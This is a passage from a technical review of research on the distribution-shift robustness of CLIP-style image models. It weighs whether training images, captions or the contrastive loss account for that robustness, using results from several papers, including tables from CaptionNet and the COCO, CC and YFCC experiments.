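Changing the training images affects robustness under both kinds of supervision, while changing the supervision has little effect on either set of images. Neither captions nor a contrastive loss is enough to make a model trained on ImageNet photographs robust, and a model trained on YFCC photographs can be robust without a text encoder. These experiments do not rule out that a contrastive loss helps only when the images are diverse. A classifier trained on YFCC-15M without SimCLR would test this, but the best one Fang and colleagues trained reached 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison.

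The ImageNet test of the three losses is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Fang and colleagues presumably used ImageNet labels to turn the encoders into classifiers, and that step removes most of the effective robustness even from CLIP. When Radford and colleagues did this with CLIP's image encoder, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. A loss that made the encoder more robust might therefore show little benefit in this test. The template-trained model on ImageNet-Captions partly addresses this problem, since it had no separately fitted classifier and was still no more robust than a model trained on labels.

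One image-only method, the masked autoencoder (MAE), was a partial exception. It learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, without a contrastive loss. Trained on ImageNet, it had more effective robustness than the other methods, though still much less than CLIP. Fang and colleagues call the reason an open question. The training method evidently can have some effect on robustness when the images are held fixed, even if that effect has little to do with language or contrast.

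SimCLR may have an effect of this kind on YFCC-15M. NoCLIP had a stage of image-only training that the CLIP-style model did not, so its similar robustness could be the result of a small decrease from removing the text encoder and a small increase from the extra training. There is a hint of this in the results for SLIP, a set of models that Mu and colleagues trained on YFCC-15M with the SimCLR and CLIP losses together. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, measured an average effective robustness of 10.6 points for the SLIP models and 5.4 for the CLIP-style models from Mu's team.

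### Does YFCC-15M make models robust at all?

Shi and colleagues' main argument is that the CLIP-style models have no real advantage, and only appear to have one because ImageNet is used as the reference test set.

An ImageNet classifier is tested on images like those it learned from, while a YFCC model is not. The YFCC model therefore scores lower on ImageNet than its general ability would suggest, so the trend predicts a low score on the shifted set, which the model easily beats. Shi and colleagues checked this by building a second reference set from held-out YFCC photographs, with labels taken from captions much as NoCLIP's were. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, but with YFCC as the reference, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models.

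Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference accuracies, $x$ on ImageNet and $y$ on YFCC:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x, y)) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

The two weights and the constant $b$ come from a regression over 103 models trained on ImageNet, YFCC or mixtures of the two. The regression fits a plane instead of the usual trend line, and effective robustness is a model's height above that plane. For ImageNetV2, the plane fits better than the line, with an $R^2$ of 0.999 instead of 0.990.

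Most of the advantage then disappears. The average effective robustness of Shi and colleagues' own 13 YFCC models fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. For Mu and colleagues' CLIP-style models, which include Fang and colleagues' baseline, it fell from 5.4 points to −1.3. The SLIP models kept 3.2 points, but Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because SimCLR's altered copies may amount to changing the training images.

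This is a serious objection to calling YFCC models more robust, but it is mostly consistent with Fang and colleagues' account of the role of the images. In both accounts, the gap between YFCC models and ImageNet models reflects their training data. The accounts differ on whether to call the gap robustness or attribute it to a poor choice of reference.

The match between NoCLIP and the CLIP-style model is less certain under the new measure. NoCLIP was trained on labels derived from captions, so it may do especially well on a test set labelled the same way. If so, the plane would predict a higher shifted accuracy for it, and its effective robustness would be lower than the CLIP-style model's. Shi and colleagues did not include NoCLIP in their comparison. Their method also needs a test set that resembles each model's training data, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training set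 is private.

### Later comparisons with image-only training

The closest recent retest supports Fang and colleagues. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style model and a model using DINO, another image-only method, on the same 10 million images from the web collection DataComp. Both used ViT-B/16 and went through the data 20 times. With linear probes, the CLIP-style model dropped 12.8 points, from 65.8% on ImageNet to 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and the DINO model dropped 12.9 points, from 66.4% to 53.5%. On CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the CIFAR-10 test set, the DINO model dropped slightly less, losing 6.1 points against 7.9 for the CLIP-style model.

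Linear probes bring back the problem of training on ImageNet labels, though. Both models lose about as much on ImageNetV2 as ordinary ImageNet classifiers do, as expected if fitting the probe had removed any robustness advantage. NoCLIP is a more informative test here because it never trained on ImageNet photographs or their labels.

*Data or Language Supervision* covers only 10 million images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained image-only and CLIP-style models with up to 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion web images. The larger image-only models matched or exceeded the CLIP-style ones at answering questions about images. This makes it more plausible that image-only training can match CLIP-style training at CLIP's scale, but good average performance on such tasks does not establish effective robustness.

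However, *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) compared losses on the same image vectors from a pre-trained CLIP encoder and found that CLIP's loss was more robust than SimCLR or supervised training, which were about as robust as each other. The CLIP-trained model was also the only one to classify from text, so the classifier may account for some of its lead.

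### What the captions still contribute

NoCLIP has no text encoder, but it still depends on captions, which determine which tenth of the photographs have labels and what those labels are. Captions may also improve the selection, if those that name a single object tend to accompany clear pictures of it. The experiment removes the order of the words, the other details in the captions, and all the text attached to the other 13.1 million photographs. It shows that a model can remain about as robust without these, but not that it could do without captions altogether.

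Fang and colleagues think that CLIP is robust because its training images are diverse, and that language helps indirectly by making it easier to train on diverse images. Collecting consistent class labels for such images is difficult, and many images do not fit any class on a fixed list. Captions come with the images and can be about anything, so a model that learns from them can use photographs that a labelled dataset would leave out.

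The YFCC figures support the practical part of this argument, since the text search found a usable ImageNet label for only 11.4% of the photographs. But captions aren't the only way to use the rest, because SimCLR learned from all of the photographs without any text. *Quality Not Quantity* kept CLIP-style training and compared YFCC with five other public collections. Performance under shift differed substantially between collections, and none was best on every shift. The benefit of a collection therefore depends on which kind of shift the model will face, so "diverse" is too simple a description of a good one.

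The experiments so far lack an accurate classifier that learns from web photographs without a text encoder or a contrastive loss. The failed attempt from random weights had only 1.7 million noisy labels, but better use of the captions can supply many more. In *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024) treated every word fragment in a caption as a label and trained on about 1.3 billion image-text pairs. Their model reached 85.0% on ImageNet with a linear probe, compared with 83.9% for a comparable CLIP-style model. Plain classification can therefore be as accurate as caption matching at this scale, so researchers can compare the robustness of the two losses without relying on SimCLR.

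## If captions are turned into labels, does the training loss still matter?

In 2022, Feuer and colleagues compared the two losses on several web collections, without a SimCLR stage. They trained CLIP-style models on captions and ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers on class labels taken from captions. They concluded that the loss matters and that the better loss depends on the images. Their results support a weaker claim, because several comparisons involve models of different accuracy or different sets of images.

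### From a caption to a label

The labelling rule looks for class names in the text. Feuer and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph whose caption mentions elephants and a zoo. They cut the caption into short runs of words, such as "elephant", "elephant one" and "one of", and look up each run in a list that maps terms to numbered classes. The terms "elephant", "elephants" and "African elephant" all map to class 10, and "zoo" maps to class 11.

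The caption therefore matches two classes. Feuer and colleagues tried three ways of handling this:

- The strict rule accepts a caption only if it matches exactly one class, so it discards the photograph.
- The single-class rule keeps the first match and labels the photograph as class 10.
- The multi-class rule keeps every match, up to 25, and labels the photograph as both 10 and 11.

All three rules discard captions that match nothing. Fang and colleagues' search for NoCLIP's labels was a simple version of the strict rule.

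The list of terms also affects accuracy. On YFCC, with the strict rule and about the same number of images, replacing the default ImageNet class names with Feuer and colleagues' own list raised the classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 12.4% to 14.8%.

### Different collections, different winners

Feuer and colleagues report that cross-entropy models are at least as robust as CLIP-style models when both are trained on LAION images, and sometimes more robust when trained on CC-12M, a web dataset that Google assembled to train captioning models. When trained on YFCC, they found the cross-entropy models were always less robust. They mainly measure robustness by average accuracy on four shifted test sets, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The table gives ImageNet accuracy first and the shifted average second, in %.

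| Collection | Training images (millions) | CLIP-style | Cross-entropy on caption-derived labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 2.3 | 14.3 / 7.1 | 12.4 / 5.1 |
| YFCC | 3.9 | 23.8 / 12.0 | 20.8 / 8.0 |
| CC-12M | 2.4 | 18.9 / 15.8 | 21.1 / 17.0 |
| LAION | 2.6 | 33.2 / 24.2 | 31.3 / 21.6 |
| LAION | 13.7 (CLIP-style), 8 (cross-entropy) | 35.1 / 25.7 | 34.2 / 28.6 |

Cross-entropy's clearest win is in the last row, where the two models did not see the same images. Only about 20% of LAION captions match a class, so finding 8 million labelled images would take roughly 40 million pairs. The classifier therefore probably drew on a much larger part of LAION than the CLIP-style model did, and used only images whose captions named an ImageNet class. In the LAION pair of equal size, the classifier is behind on both measures, though its results vary across the shifted sets. It leads by 4.2 points on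 ImageNet-Sketch and trails by 9.9 on ImageNet-R.

On CC-12M the classifier is ahead on both measures, which could mean that it is more robust or just more accurate. A CLIP-style model trained on all 9.7 million CC-12M pairs scored 24.5% on ImageNet and 21.4% on the shifted sets. Interpolating between the two CLIP-style models (a rough calculation, not Feuer and colleagues' own) gives a shifted average of 18.0% at the classifier's ImageNet accuracy. The classifier scored 17.0%, so by this estimate it is no more robust than a CLIP-style model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

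The YFCC result is better supported. The same kind of interpolation puts the classifier trained on 3.9 million images about 2 points below CLIP-style models on the shifted sets at equal ImageNet accuracy. But "always" is a little too strong, because one YFCC classifier, with 16.4% on ImageNet and 7.8% on the shifted sets, did about as well as a CLIP-style model that scored 16.5% and 7.6% after training on a different selection of images.

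This weakens Fang and colleagues' argument from NoCLIP. Their YFCC classifier without SimCLR was too inaccurate for a useful comparison. Feuer and colleagues' classifiers reached up to 20.8% on ImageNet, and most were less robust than CLIP-style models. Some of NoCLIP's robustness may therefore come from SimCLR, but the networks and training recipes also differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

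Feuer and colleagues suspect that YFCC is worse for cross-entropy because its labels are of lower quality. The match rate is about 20% on both YFCC and LAION, so the number of labels does not explain the difference. LAION's makers had used a CLIP model to remove pairs in which the text did not fit the image, while YFCC had no comparable filter. Feuer and colleagues could not check label quality directly because neither collection has human labels. If they are right, the classifier's good results on LAION depend partly on CLIP, which helped choose its training data.

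### CaptionNet: both losses at higher accuracy

Most of these models get fewer than a third of the ImageNet images right. To compare the losses at higher accuracy, Feuer and colleagues built CaptionNet, which covers only 100 ImageNet classes. Its images come from four sources:

- ImageNet-100 has 124,000 images with human labels. It combines part of ImageNet-Captions with over 50,000 newly labelled Flickr photographs that even out the classes.
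- OpenImages-100 has 135,000 images with human labels, from Google's OpenImages collection.
- LAION-100 has 454,000 images with caption-derived labels.
- YFCC-100 has 375,000 images with caption-derived labels.

The researchers found the new photographs by searching Flickr for each class and checking the results by hand. They could use 96% of the results for "lion" but only 27% of those for "feather boa".

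Both kinds of model use a ResNet-50 image encoder. The CLIP-style models train on captions. The classifiers train on human labels where these exist and on caption-derived labels elsewhere, so the quality of the supervision changes along with the loss. The next table gives standard accuracy, now on the 100 classes, followed by the average over the same four shifted sets.

| Training images | Number | CLIP-style (%) | Cross-entropy (%) |
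|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 124,000 | 57.4 / 21.7 | 80.1 / 33.3 |
| LAION-100 | 454,000 | 40.2 / 24.4 | 0 / 0 |
| YFCC-100 | 375,000 | 37.8 / 15.9 | 0 / 0 |
| ImageNet-100 + LAION-100 | 578,000 | 58.3 / 31.7 | 81.1 / 43.8 |
| ImageNet-100 + YFCC-100 | 499,000 | 63.7 / 25.4 | 77.3 / 36.1 |
| ImageNet-100 + YFCC images of all 1,000 classes | 2.4 million | 66.8 / 27.2 | 55.3 / 18.1 |
| ImageNet-100 + YFCC images of all 1,000 classes | 4.1 million | 69.8 / 32.7 | 55.3 / 17.9 |

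In this table, adding LAION-100 to ImageNet-100 raises accuracy on the standard images by only about a point under either loss, but it raises average accuracy under distribution shift by 10.0 points with captions and 10.5 with labels. The new images made both models more robust by nearly the same amount, as Fang and colleagues' account predicts.

The individual test sets indicate what the new images contributed:

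| Shifted set | CLIP-style, before and after adding LAION-100 (%) | Cross-entropy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 47.4 → 47.6 | 71.0 → 72.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 8.5 → 10.2 | 9.4 → 12.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 16.3 → 34.2 | 23.0 → 41.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 14.6 → 34.8 | 29.7 → 47.8 |

Almost all of the LAION gain is on renditions and sketches, probably because LAION contains drawings and product pictures, which ImageNet mostly lacks. Adding YFCC-100, which consists of Flickr photographs, raised ImageNet-Sketch accuracy by less than 2 points under either loss. The LAION gain therefore seems to come more from learning to recognise drawings than from a general resistance to distribution shift.

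### Where the loss does make a difference

When trained only on LAION-100 or YFCC-100, the classifiers learned nothing, while CLIP-style models reached about 40% accuracy. Feuer and colleagues call such data unlearnable with cross-entropy on caption-derived labels alone. The labels are poor. Two of the three largest classes in YFCC-100 are "orange" and "fly", which in captions often mean a colour or an action. Class sizes also vary widely, from 62,610 images for "grand piano" to 19 for "border terrier".

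But caption-derived labels can be useful without human ones. The same researchers trained a classifier on 2.6 million LAION images, labelled this way with all 1,000 classes, that reached 31.3% on ImageNet. The failure therefore seems to be specific to these small, unbalanced sets.

Adding training images of classes outside the test also affects the two losses differently. Feuer and colleagues added millions of YFCC images matched to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, though the test covers only 100 of them. The CLIP-style model's standard accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.8%, and its shifted average rose from 21.7% to 32.7%. The classifier's standard accuracy fell from 80.1% to 55.3%.

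One reason could be that a captioned image of an untested class still contains words and visual patterns that help with the tested ones. Another could be label noise, since over 95% of the images in the larger mixture had labels derived from captions rather than assigned by people. The experiment shows a practical advantage of CLIP-style training on messy data, but it doesn't identify the cause, because it changed the classes and the noise together. Models on these mixtures may also have trained for 64 passes instead of 256.

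### Noisy labels and missing words

To isolate the effect of label noise, Feuer and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet-100 images with labels from different sources. Classifiers trained on human labels reached 80.1% accuracy. Those trained on labels from a large CLIP model, 90% of which were correct, reached 77.8%. Those trained on labels derived from captions, 89% of which were correct, reached only 71.4%, even after the researchers controlled for the number of images.

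The kind of error evidently matters as well as the number. Text matching makes nearly random errors, while a CLIP model is more likely to confuse things that look alike. Feuer and colleagues suggest that these confusions do less harm. This would also help explain why cross-entropy does badly on YFCC.

Another experiment tested whether CLIP-style models use caption words that are not class names. The researchers blanked out every token (a word or piece of a word) that did not appear in the class names or the prompt. Accuracy on the 100 classes fell from 57.4% to 47.6%, and average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell from 21.7% to 17.7%. The other words therefore help the model learn the tested classes. The two accuracies fell roughly in proportion, so there is no sign that these words specifically improve robustness.

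Word order seems to matter much less. A CLIP-style model trained on all of YFCC-15M scored 32.4% on ImageNet and 17.8% on the shifted sets. With the words of every caption shuffled, it scored 33.3% and 19.0%. Feuer and colleagues also replaced each letter with another a fixed distance away in the alphabet, which destroys nearly all recognisable words. Accuracy fell to 23.8%, but the model stayed close to the usual trend for CLIP-style models. The text encoder therefore does not need to understand sentences for YFCC models to be more robust than ImageNet models.

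### More accurate or more robust?

In the CaptionNet table, cross-entropy often has the higher shifted average, but it usually has much higher standard accuracy too. Feuer and colleagues therefore also report the shifted average divided by standard accuracy. They call this the effective robustness ratio and recommend it only for models of similar accuracy.

Despite its name, the ratio of shifted to standard accuracy does not measure effective robustness. On the invented trend line from the first section, $\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) - 0.6$, a model with 50% standard accuracy has 35.4% shifted accuracy, a ratio of 0.71. A model with 90% standard accuracy has 83.2% shifted accuracy, a ratio of 0.92. Both have zero effective robustness, but the ratio makes the more accurate model look much more robust.

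The ImageNet-100 results show the same problem. The cross-entropy classifier trained on human labels has a higher ratio than the CLIP-style model (0.416 against 0.378), but its ratio falls when worse labels make it less accurate. When trained on labels taken only from photo titles, the classifier scored 57.9% on the standard images and 21.4% on the shifted ones, close to the CLIP-style model's 57.4% and 21.7%.

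At equal accuracy, the difference between the losses disappears. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the title-based labels covered only about half of the images. Still, it repeats Fang and colleagues' null result at nearly twice the accuracy of their caption-trained model, though on an easier task with 100 classes.

One of the most striking CaptionNet results is reported inconsistently. Feuer and colleagues write that a classifier trained on ImageNet-100, OpenImages-100 and LAION-100 comes close to rivalling CLIP. Their main table gives it a shifted average of 54.6%, against 70.7% for CLIP, but the accuracies they list for it on the four shifted sets average only 46.1%. The standard accuracies also differ slightly (83.3% and 82.5%), so the two entries may come from different runs.

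A later experiment by Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, makes the claim more convincing. They used the same four sources, searched for good training settings and trained on up to 2.4 million images. Their best ResNet-50 classifier reached 92.7% accuracy on the 100 classes and 70.2% on the shifted sets, which they describe as comparable to a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. They found no dataset size at which CLIP's loss gave more robustness than cross-entropy.

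That classifier only has to recognise 100 classes and was trained on images chosen for them, whereas CLIP is not specialised in this way. The follow-up also defines robustness as average accuracy on shifted images, so it does not separate robustness from accuracy any better than the first paper did. Its comparison of training data is more informative. With about 1.2 million training images each, a classifier trained on ImageNet scored 95.6% on the standard images and 50.5% on the shifted ones, while one trained on the mixed sources scored 90.8% and 65.5%. The mixed sources had more images of each tested class, but quantity alone would be expected to raise standard accuracy too, and standard accuracy was lower.

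The follow-up also repeated Fang and colleagues' template experiment on ImageNet-100, and CLIP's loss and cross-entropy gave similar accuracy and robustness. This again suggests that the two kinds of model differ mainly because of the information in their captions and labels, and less because of the loss.

That information is coarse. Feuer and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on 10 million YFCC images after removing every caption that contained an ImageNet class term. The model still reached 32.9% accuracy on the 100 varied classes of ImageNet-100, but only 3.4% on 100 dog breeds. A classifier trained on labels derived from captions could not have used these images. So captions can teach a model broad distinctions between things they never name, but they seem to teach little about fine ones.

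### Can trends at low accuracy predict high accuracy?

Fang and colleagues' null result on ImageNet-Captions comes from models less accurate than OpenAI's best CLIP model, so applying it to CLIP assumes that the same trends hold at higher accuracy. Feuer and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when the loss changes, even if the dataset stays the same. They think a line fitted to less accurate models can be safely extended to more accurate ones only if the architecture, loss, dataset, labelling method and test measure are all fixed.

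Their evidence is a plot of nearly 1,000 models. At very high ImageNet accuracy, cross-entropy models' accuracy on shifted data rises faster than the fitted line predicts and approaches that of CLIP-style models. In the 2023 follow-up, some newer network designs also depart from the old trend on some shifts, even when the training data is the same.

The plot does not isolate the effect of the loss, because its models also differ in training data and architecture. But the warning is reasonable, and it also applies to Feuer and colleagues' own result on YFCC, which comes from classifiers with 12% to 21% accuracy and might not hold for better ones. Judging by the plot, extrapolating from weak models would tend to exaggerate CLIP's advantage over strong classifiers.

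### Classification on a billion captions

Since then, two groups have trained much more accurate classifiers using caption words as labels. Neither group limits the labels to the classes of a particular test, so both avoid one weakness of Feuer and colleagues' rule.

*CatLIP* (Mehta, Horton and colleagues, 2024) extracts the nouns from each caption and looks them up in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Each meaning that occurs more than 500 times becomes a label, and the model learns to predict whether each label applies to an image. Training on DataComp's 1.3 billion image-text pairs was 2.7 times faster with this method than with CLIP-style training. With a linear probe, a ViT-B/16 trained this way reached 80.1% on ImageNet.

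SuperClass, the method that Huang and colleagues developed, skips the selection of nouns and uses all of a caption's tokens, out of 49,152 possible ones. If $x_c$ is the model's score for token $c$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\sum_c \hat{y}_c \log \frac{\exp(x_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(x_{c'})},$$

where $\hat{y}_c$ is the share of the label given to token $c$. It is zero for tokens that are not in the caption, and the shares add up to one. With only one token this is ordinary cross-entropy.

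Rare tokens get larger shares than common ones. A token's weight is the logarithm of the total number of captions divided by one more than the number that contain the token, so a word in half of all captions has a weight of about 0.7, and a word in one caption out of 10,000 has a weight of about 9.2. The weights are then scaled into shares that add up to one. This reduces the influence of words such as "the" without removing them. Removing common words altogether made the model slightly less accurate.

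With the same network, batch size and number of training images, SuperClass was slightly ahead of CLIP-style training:

| Images seen in training | CLIP-style, linear probe on ImageNet (%) | SuperClass, linear probe on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| 512 million | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| 1.28 billion | 81.9 | 82.6 |

The batches held about 16,000 images, which may have put CLIP's loss at a disadvantage, since Huang and colleagues say it works best with more than 64,000. With batches of 90,000, SuperClass still led in zero-shot classification, with 79.7% against CLIP's 79.0%. To get the 79.7%, however, the researchers had to freeze the SuperClass image encoder and train a text encoder to match it with a contrastive loss.

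SuperClass ignores word order, so its accuracy is consistent with the finding that shuffling captions does no harm. It also shows that cross-entropy can learn from noisy captions without human labels, if there are enough captions and every word is used as a label. The failures on LAION-100 and YFCC-100 were therefore not a general limit of the loss.

It is still unclear whether either method produces robust models. Huang and colleagues report no results on shifted test sets, and Mehta and colleagues' scaling experiments use ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes. Testing SuperClass with linear probes would also bring back the problem of training on ImageNet labels. CatLIP could avoid this problem for some classes, because about 40% of ImageNet's classes exactly match WordNet meanings found in DataComp captions. For those classes, researchers could test the model's own outputs on shifted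 images without ImageNet training, and compare them with those of a CLIP-style model trained on the same pairs.

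## Do captions teach better image features than images alone?

The classifiers trained on caption-derived labels all still learned from text in some form. In 2022, Santurkar and colleagues made a stricter comparison by training one model on images with captions and another on the same images alone. The captions led to a better image encoder when there were enough images and the captions were reasonably descriptive, but to a worse one when there were few images or the captions had little to do with them.

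"Better" here means higher transfer accuracy. The researchers fitted linear probes on 12 other classification datasets and averaged the accuracies. The datasets cover aircraft, birds, cars, flowers, food, pets, textures, scenes and everyday objects. Transfer accuracy and effective robustness are different measures, so the result does not contradict Fang and colleagues' finding that language adds little effective robustness.

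### Making the two methods comparable

SimCLR suits the image-only side of the comparison because its loss has the same form as CLIP's. Santurkar and colleagues gave both models a ResNet-50 image encoder and the same training images. They tuned each method's training settings on COCO and reused them on the other datasets. The four mismatches listed in the first section remained, including CLIP's separate text network and its smaller number of negatives.

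The random alterations of the training images had a large effect on transfer accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues trained both models with SimCLR's alterations, which are much stronger than CLIP's usual cropping and resizing. When they trained on COCO with CLIP's milder alterations instead, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.8% for the CLIP-style model and from 56.0% to 5.2% for SimCLR. SimCLR's accuracy probably fell so far because matching two nearly identical copies of an image is too easy to teach the encoder much.

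When both methods use the same image alterations, the CLIP-style model leads SimCLR by 1.5 points on COCO. If each had kept its usual alterations, SimCLR would have led by 11.2 points, reversing the conclusion.

Because SimCLR's positive example changes at every step and CLIP's normally stays the same, the researchers also trained a CLIP-style model by randomly choosing one of several captions each time an image appeared.

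### Results on COCO

COCO has about 120,000 images, labels for 80 kinds of object, and five captions per image written by paid annotators. The annotators had to describe only the important parts of the scene, avoid proper names and use at least eight words. These captions are therefore much better than ordinary web text.

| Training on COCO | Accuracy on COCO's own labels (%) | Transfer accuracy (%) |
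|---|---|---|
| Object labels | 90.6 | 47.2 |
| SimCLR | 89.0 | 56.0 |
| CLIP-style, one fixed caption | 88.4 | 57.5 |
| SimCLR, matching images that share an object | 89.3 | 58.7 |
| CLIP-style, one of five captions at each step | 89.8 | 61.3 |

The accuracies on COCO's own labels have error margins of about 1.6 points, so their order means little. The transfer differences are larger than their margins of 0.1 to 0.2 points. Those margins account for the choice of test images and for refitting the probes, but not for retraining the encoder, so the single-caption model's 1.5-point lead over SimCLR is less certain than they suggest. The single-caption model is ahead on nine of the 12 datasets, and SimCLR is slightly ahead on birds, pets and scenes. The five-caption model beats SimCLR on all 12.

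The fourth row is a control that Santurkar and colleagues report only in their appendix. SimCLR's positive was an altered copy of a different image that shared at least one object with the original. This model had no text encoder and no captions, but it transferred better than the model with a single caption. A caption may therefore help largely by indicating which images belong together, and object labels can provide some of the same information. They provide it poorly when used for ordinary label prediction, which gave by far the worst transfer in the table.

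### How many captioned images does it take?

COCO is small and unusually clean, so Santurkar and colleagues repeated the comparison on two web collections. The first, Conceptual Captions (CC), is a smaller forerunner of CC-12M, with about 3.3 million images and the descriptive text that web pages attach to them. Its makers kept only 0.2% of the original pairs and replaced names with general terms, so "Justin Timberlake" became "pop artist". The second, the full YFCC, has 99.2 million Flickr photographs with their unfiltered titles. The researchers trained on random subsets of each. The table gives transfer accuracy in %.

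| Training images | CC, SimCLR | CC, CLIP-style | YFCC, SimCLR | YFCC, CLIP-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 34.7 |
| 200,000 | 55.3 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 |
| 500,000 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| 2 million | 54.5 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 63.9 |

SimCLR's accuracy hardly depends on the collection or the number of images, and if anything it falls slightly as images are added. The CLIP-style model is less accurate than SimCLR with the fewest images and about 9 to 11 points more accurate with the most. Santurkar and colleagues estimate that captions hurt below roughly 50,000 images on COCO, 200,000 on CC and 500,000 on YFCC, and help above those sizes.

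The number of training steps grew with the number of images. With a batch size of 1,024 and 200 passes through the data, 100,000 images give about 19,500 weight updates and 500,000 give about 97,700. The CLIP-style model may have needed the longer training as well as the extra captions. Settings tuned on COCO may also have worked poorly on small YFCC subsets, which could partly explain the sudden 19-point jump between 200,000 and 500,000 images. Both explanations are guesses, and neither would explain why SimCLR gained nothing from the same increase in steps.

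Santurkar and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude from SimCLR's flat results that a caption can be worth more than any number of images. Their appendix includes results for MoCLR, another image-only method, which other researchers had trained on 100 million images. MoCLR scored higher than the CLIP-style model trained on 2 million YFCC pairs on all 11 datasets with results for both, by an average of 2.7 points.

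Santurkar and colleagues call this advantage marginal, and achieving it took 50 times as many images, ten times as many training passes, larger batches and better image alterations. Captions therefore greatly reduced the data needed. But image-only training can get past the plateau, which seems to be specific to SimCLR in this set-up.

### Captions that describe the picture

The thresholds differ between collections, most likely because of their captions. People who post a photograph usually add context, such as the date, the event or a joke, and seldom describe what the photograph shows. One YFCC caption in the paper is about the current tenants of a house where the photographer used to live. Accessibility research distinguishes such complementary captions from descriptive ones, which could replace the image.

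Santurkar and colleagues measured descriptiveness with BLIP, an image-text model that can score how well a caption fits an image. COCO's captions scored highest on average, then CC's, then YFCC's. Transfer accuracy followed the same order. They estimated that one COCO pair was worth about two pairs from CC or five from YFCC.

The images in the three collections also differ, so this ranking alone cannot show that the captions are responsible. The next experiment kept the images fixed. The researchers took 100,000 YFCC photographs, replaced the Flickr titles with captions written by BLIP and trained again:

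| Text for the same 100,000 YFCC photographs | Transfer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (SimCLR) | 55.5 |
| Original Flickr title | 34.7 |
| One BLIP caption | 54.8 |
| One of two BLIP captions at each step | 56.9 |
| One of five BLIP captions at each step | 58.8 |
| One of ten BLIP captions at each step | 59.1 |

A single better caption per photograph added 20 points, or 19 if the average is recalculated from the scores listed for the individual datasets (53.7% rather than 54.8%). This is strong evidence that caption content affects the image encoder. But BLIP had already learned from other captioned images, so its captions contain information that the YFCC photographs and their titles do not. Even with that help, the model trained on one caption per image only matched SimCLR, and it needed several captions per image to clearly beat it.

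On 100,000 CC images, replacing each original caption with one BLIP caption raised accuracy only from 53.1% to 53.7%. A small gain is plausible because CC's creators had already filtered its text. This gain is hard to check because the appendix repeats the original captions' scores in the column for BLIP captions. Using five BLIP captions per image raised CC accuracy to 57.8%, so on CC the variety of captions mattered more than the switch to machine-written text.

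### Captions that vary from image to image

Two accurate captions of the same scene can use different words and mention different things. Santurkar and colleagues suspected that this variability makes learning harder, since the model has to learn that "car" in one caption and "duffel van" in another refer to similar objects. To test this, they wrote artificial captions for COCO from its object labels.

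Complete captions listed every labelled object in an image, such as a person, a tennis racket, a ball and a car, while incomplete captions listed a random subset. Consistent captions always used the same term for an object and the same stock phrase, while the terms and phrases in inconsistent captions varied. A caption that was both incomplete and inconsistent might describe the tennis scene as just "There is a woman."

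| Captions for COCO | Transfer accuracy, one caption (%) | Transfer accuracy, one of five at each step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, complete and consistent | 59.2 | not tested |
| Artificial, incomplete and consistent | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| Artificial, incomplete and inconsistent | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| Written by people | 57.5 | 61.3 |

With one caption per image, the encoder learned more from a plain list of objects than from a human-written sentence. Leaving objects out lowered the score by 1.5 points, and varying the words for them lowered it by another 1.1. Sampling from five captions per image recovered most of the loss, presumably because five captions together cover more of the scene and give the model several names for the same thing.

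With five captions, the order reverses and human text leads the best artificial text by 2 points. People evidently mention useful things that the 80 object labels leave out, but each caption includes only some of them. Santurkar and colleagues add that this could explain why YFCC needs so many pairs, because when text varies this much, a model may have to train on many captions before a word repeats.

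Extra captions still did not make up for having fewer images. A CLIP-style model trained on 500,000 YFCC photographs with one BLIP caption each reached 61.8%, compared with 59.1% for 100,000 photographs with ten captions each. The model with more photographs was again trained for about five times as many steps, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of extra images somewhat.

### Improving captions without a captioning model

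BLIP is an awkward remedy because anyone who already has such a model has less need to train a new one, so Santurkar and colleagues tried two simpler remedies.

They trained a simple text classifier to tell COCO captions from web captions, using only single words and two-word phrases. They then kept the web image-caption pairs whose captions it classified as COCO captions. With the number of pairs held constant, transfer accuracy rose from 53.1% to 54.2% for 100,000 CC pairs and from 58.8% to 60.4% for 500,000 YFCC pairs. The captions that were kept tended to be short, without dates, links or hashtags. Filtering also changes which images are in the training set, so some of the gain may come from the images.

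The second remedy addressed variability. The researchers showed GPT-J, a language model, four examples of paraphrased captions and had it reword the rest to get five versions of each caption. Training on these raised transfer accuracy from 57.0% to 58.8% on 200,000 CC images and from 57.5% to 58.9% on COCO. Santurkar and colleagues write that the paraphrases close more than half of the gap between one and five human captions on COCO, but by their own figures it is a little over a third (1.4 of 3.8 points). The smaller share makes sense if much of the benefit of five annotators is that they notice different things, since a language model that cannot see the picture can only change the wording.

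### Why better features need not mean more robustness

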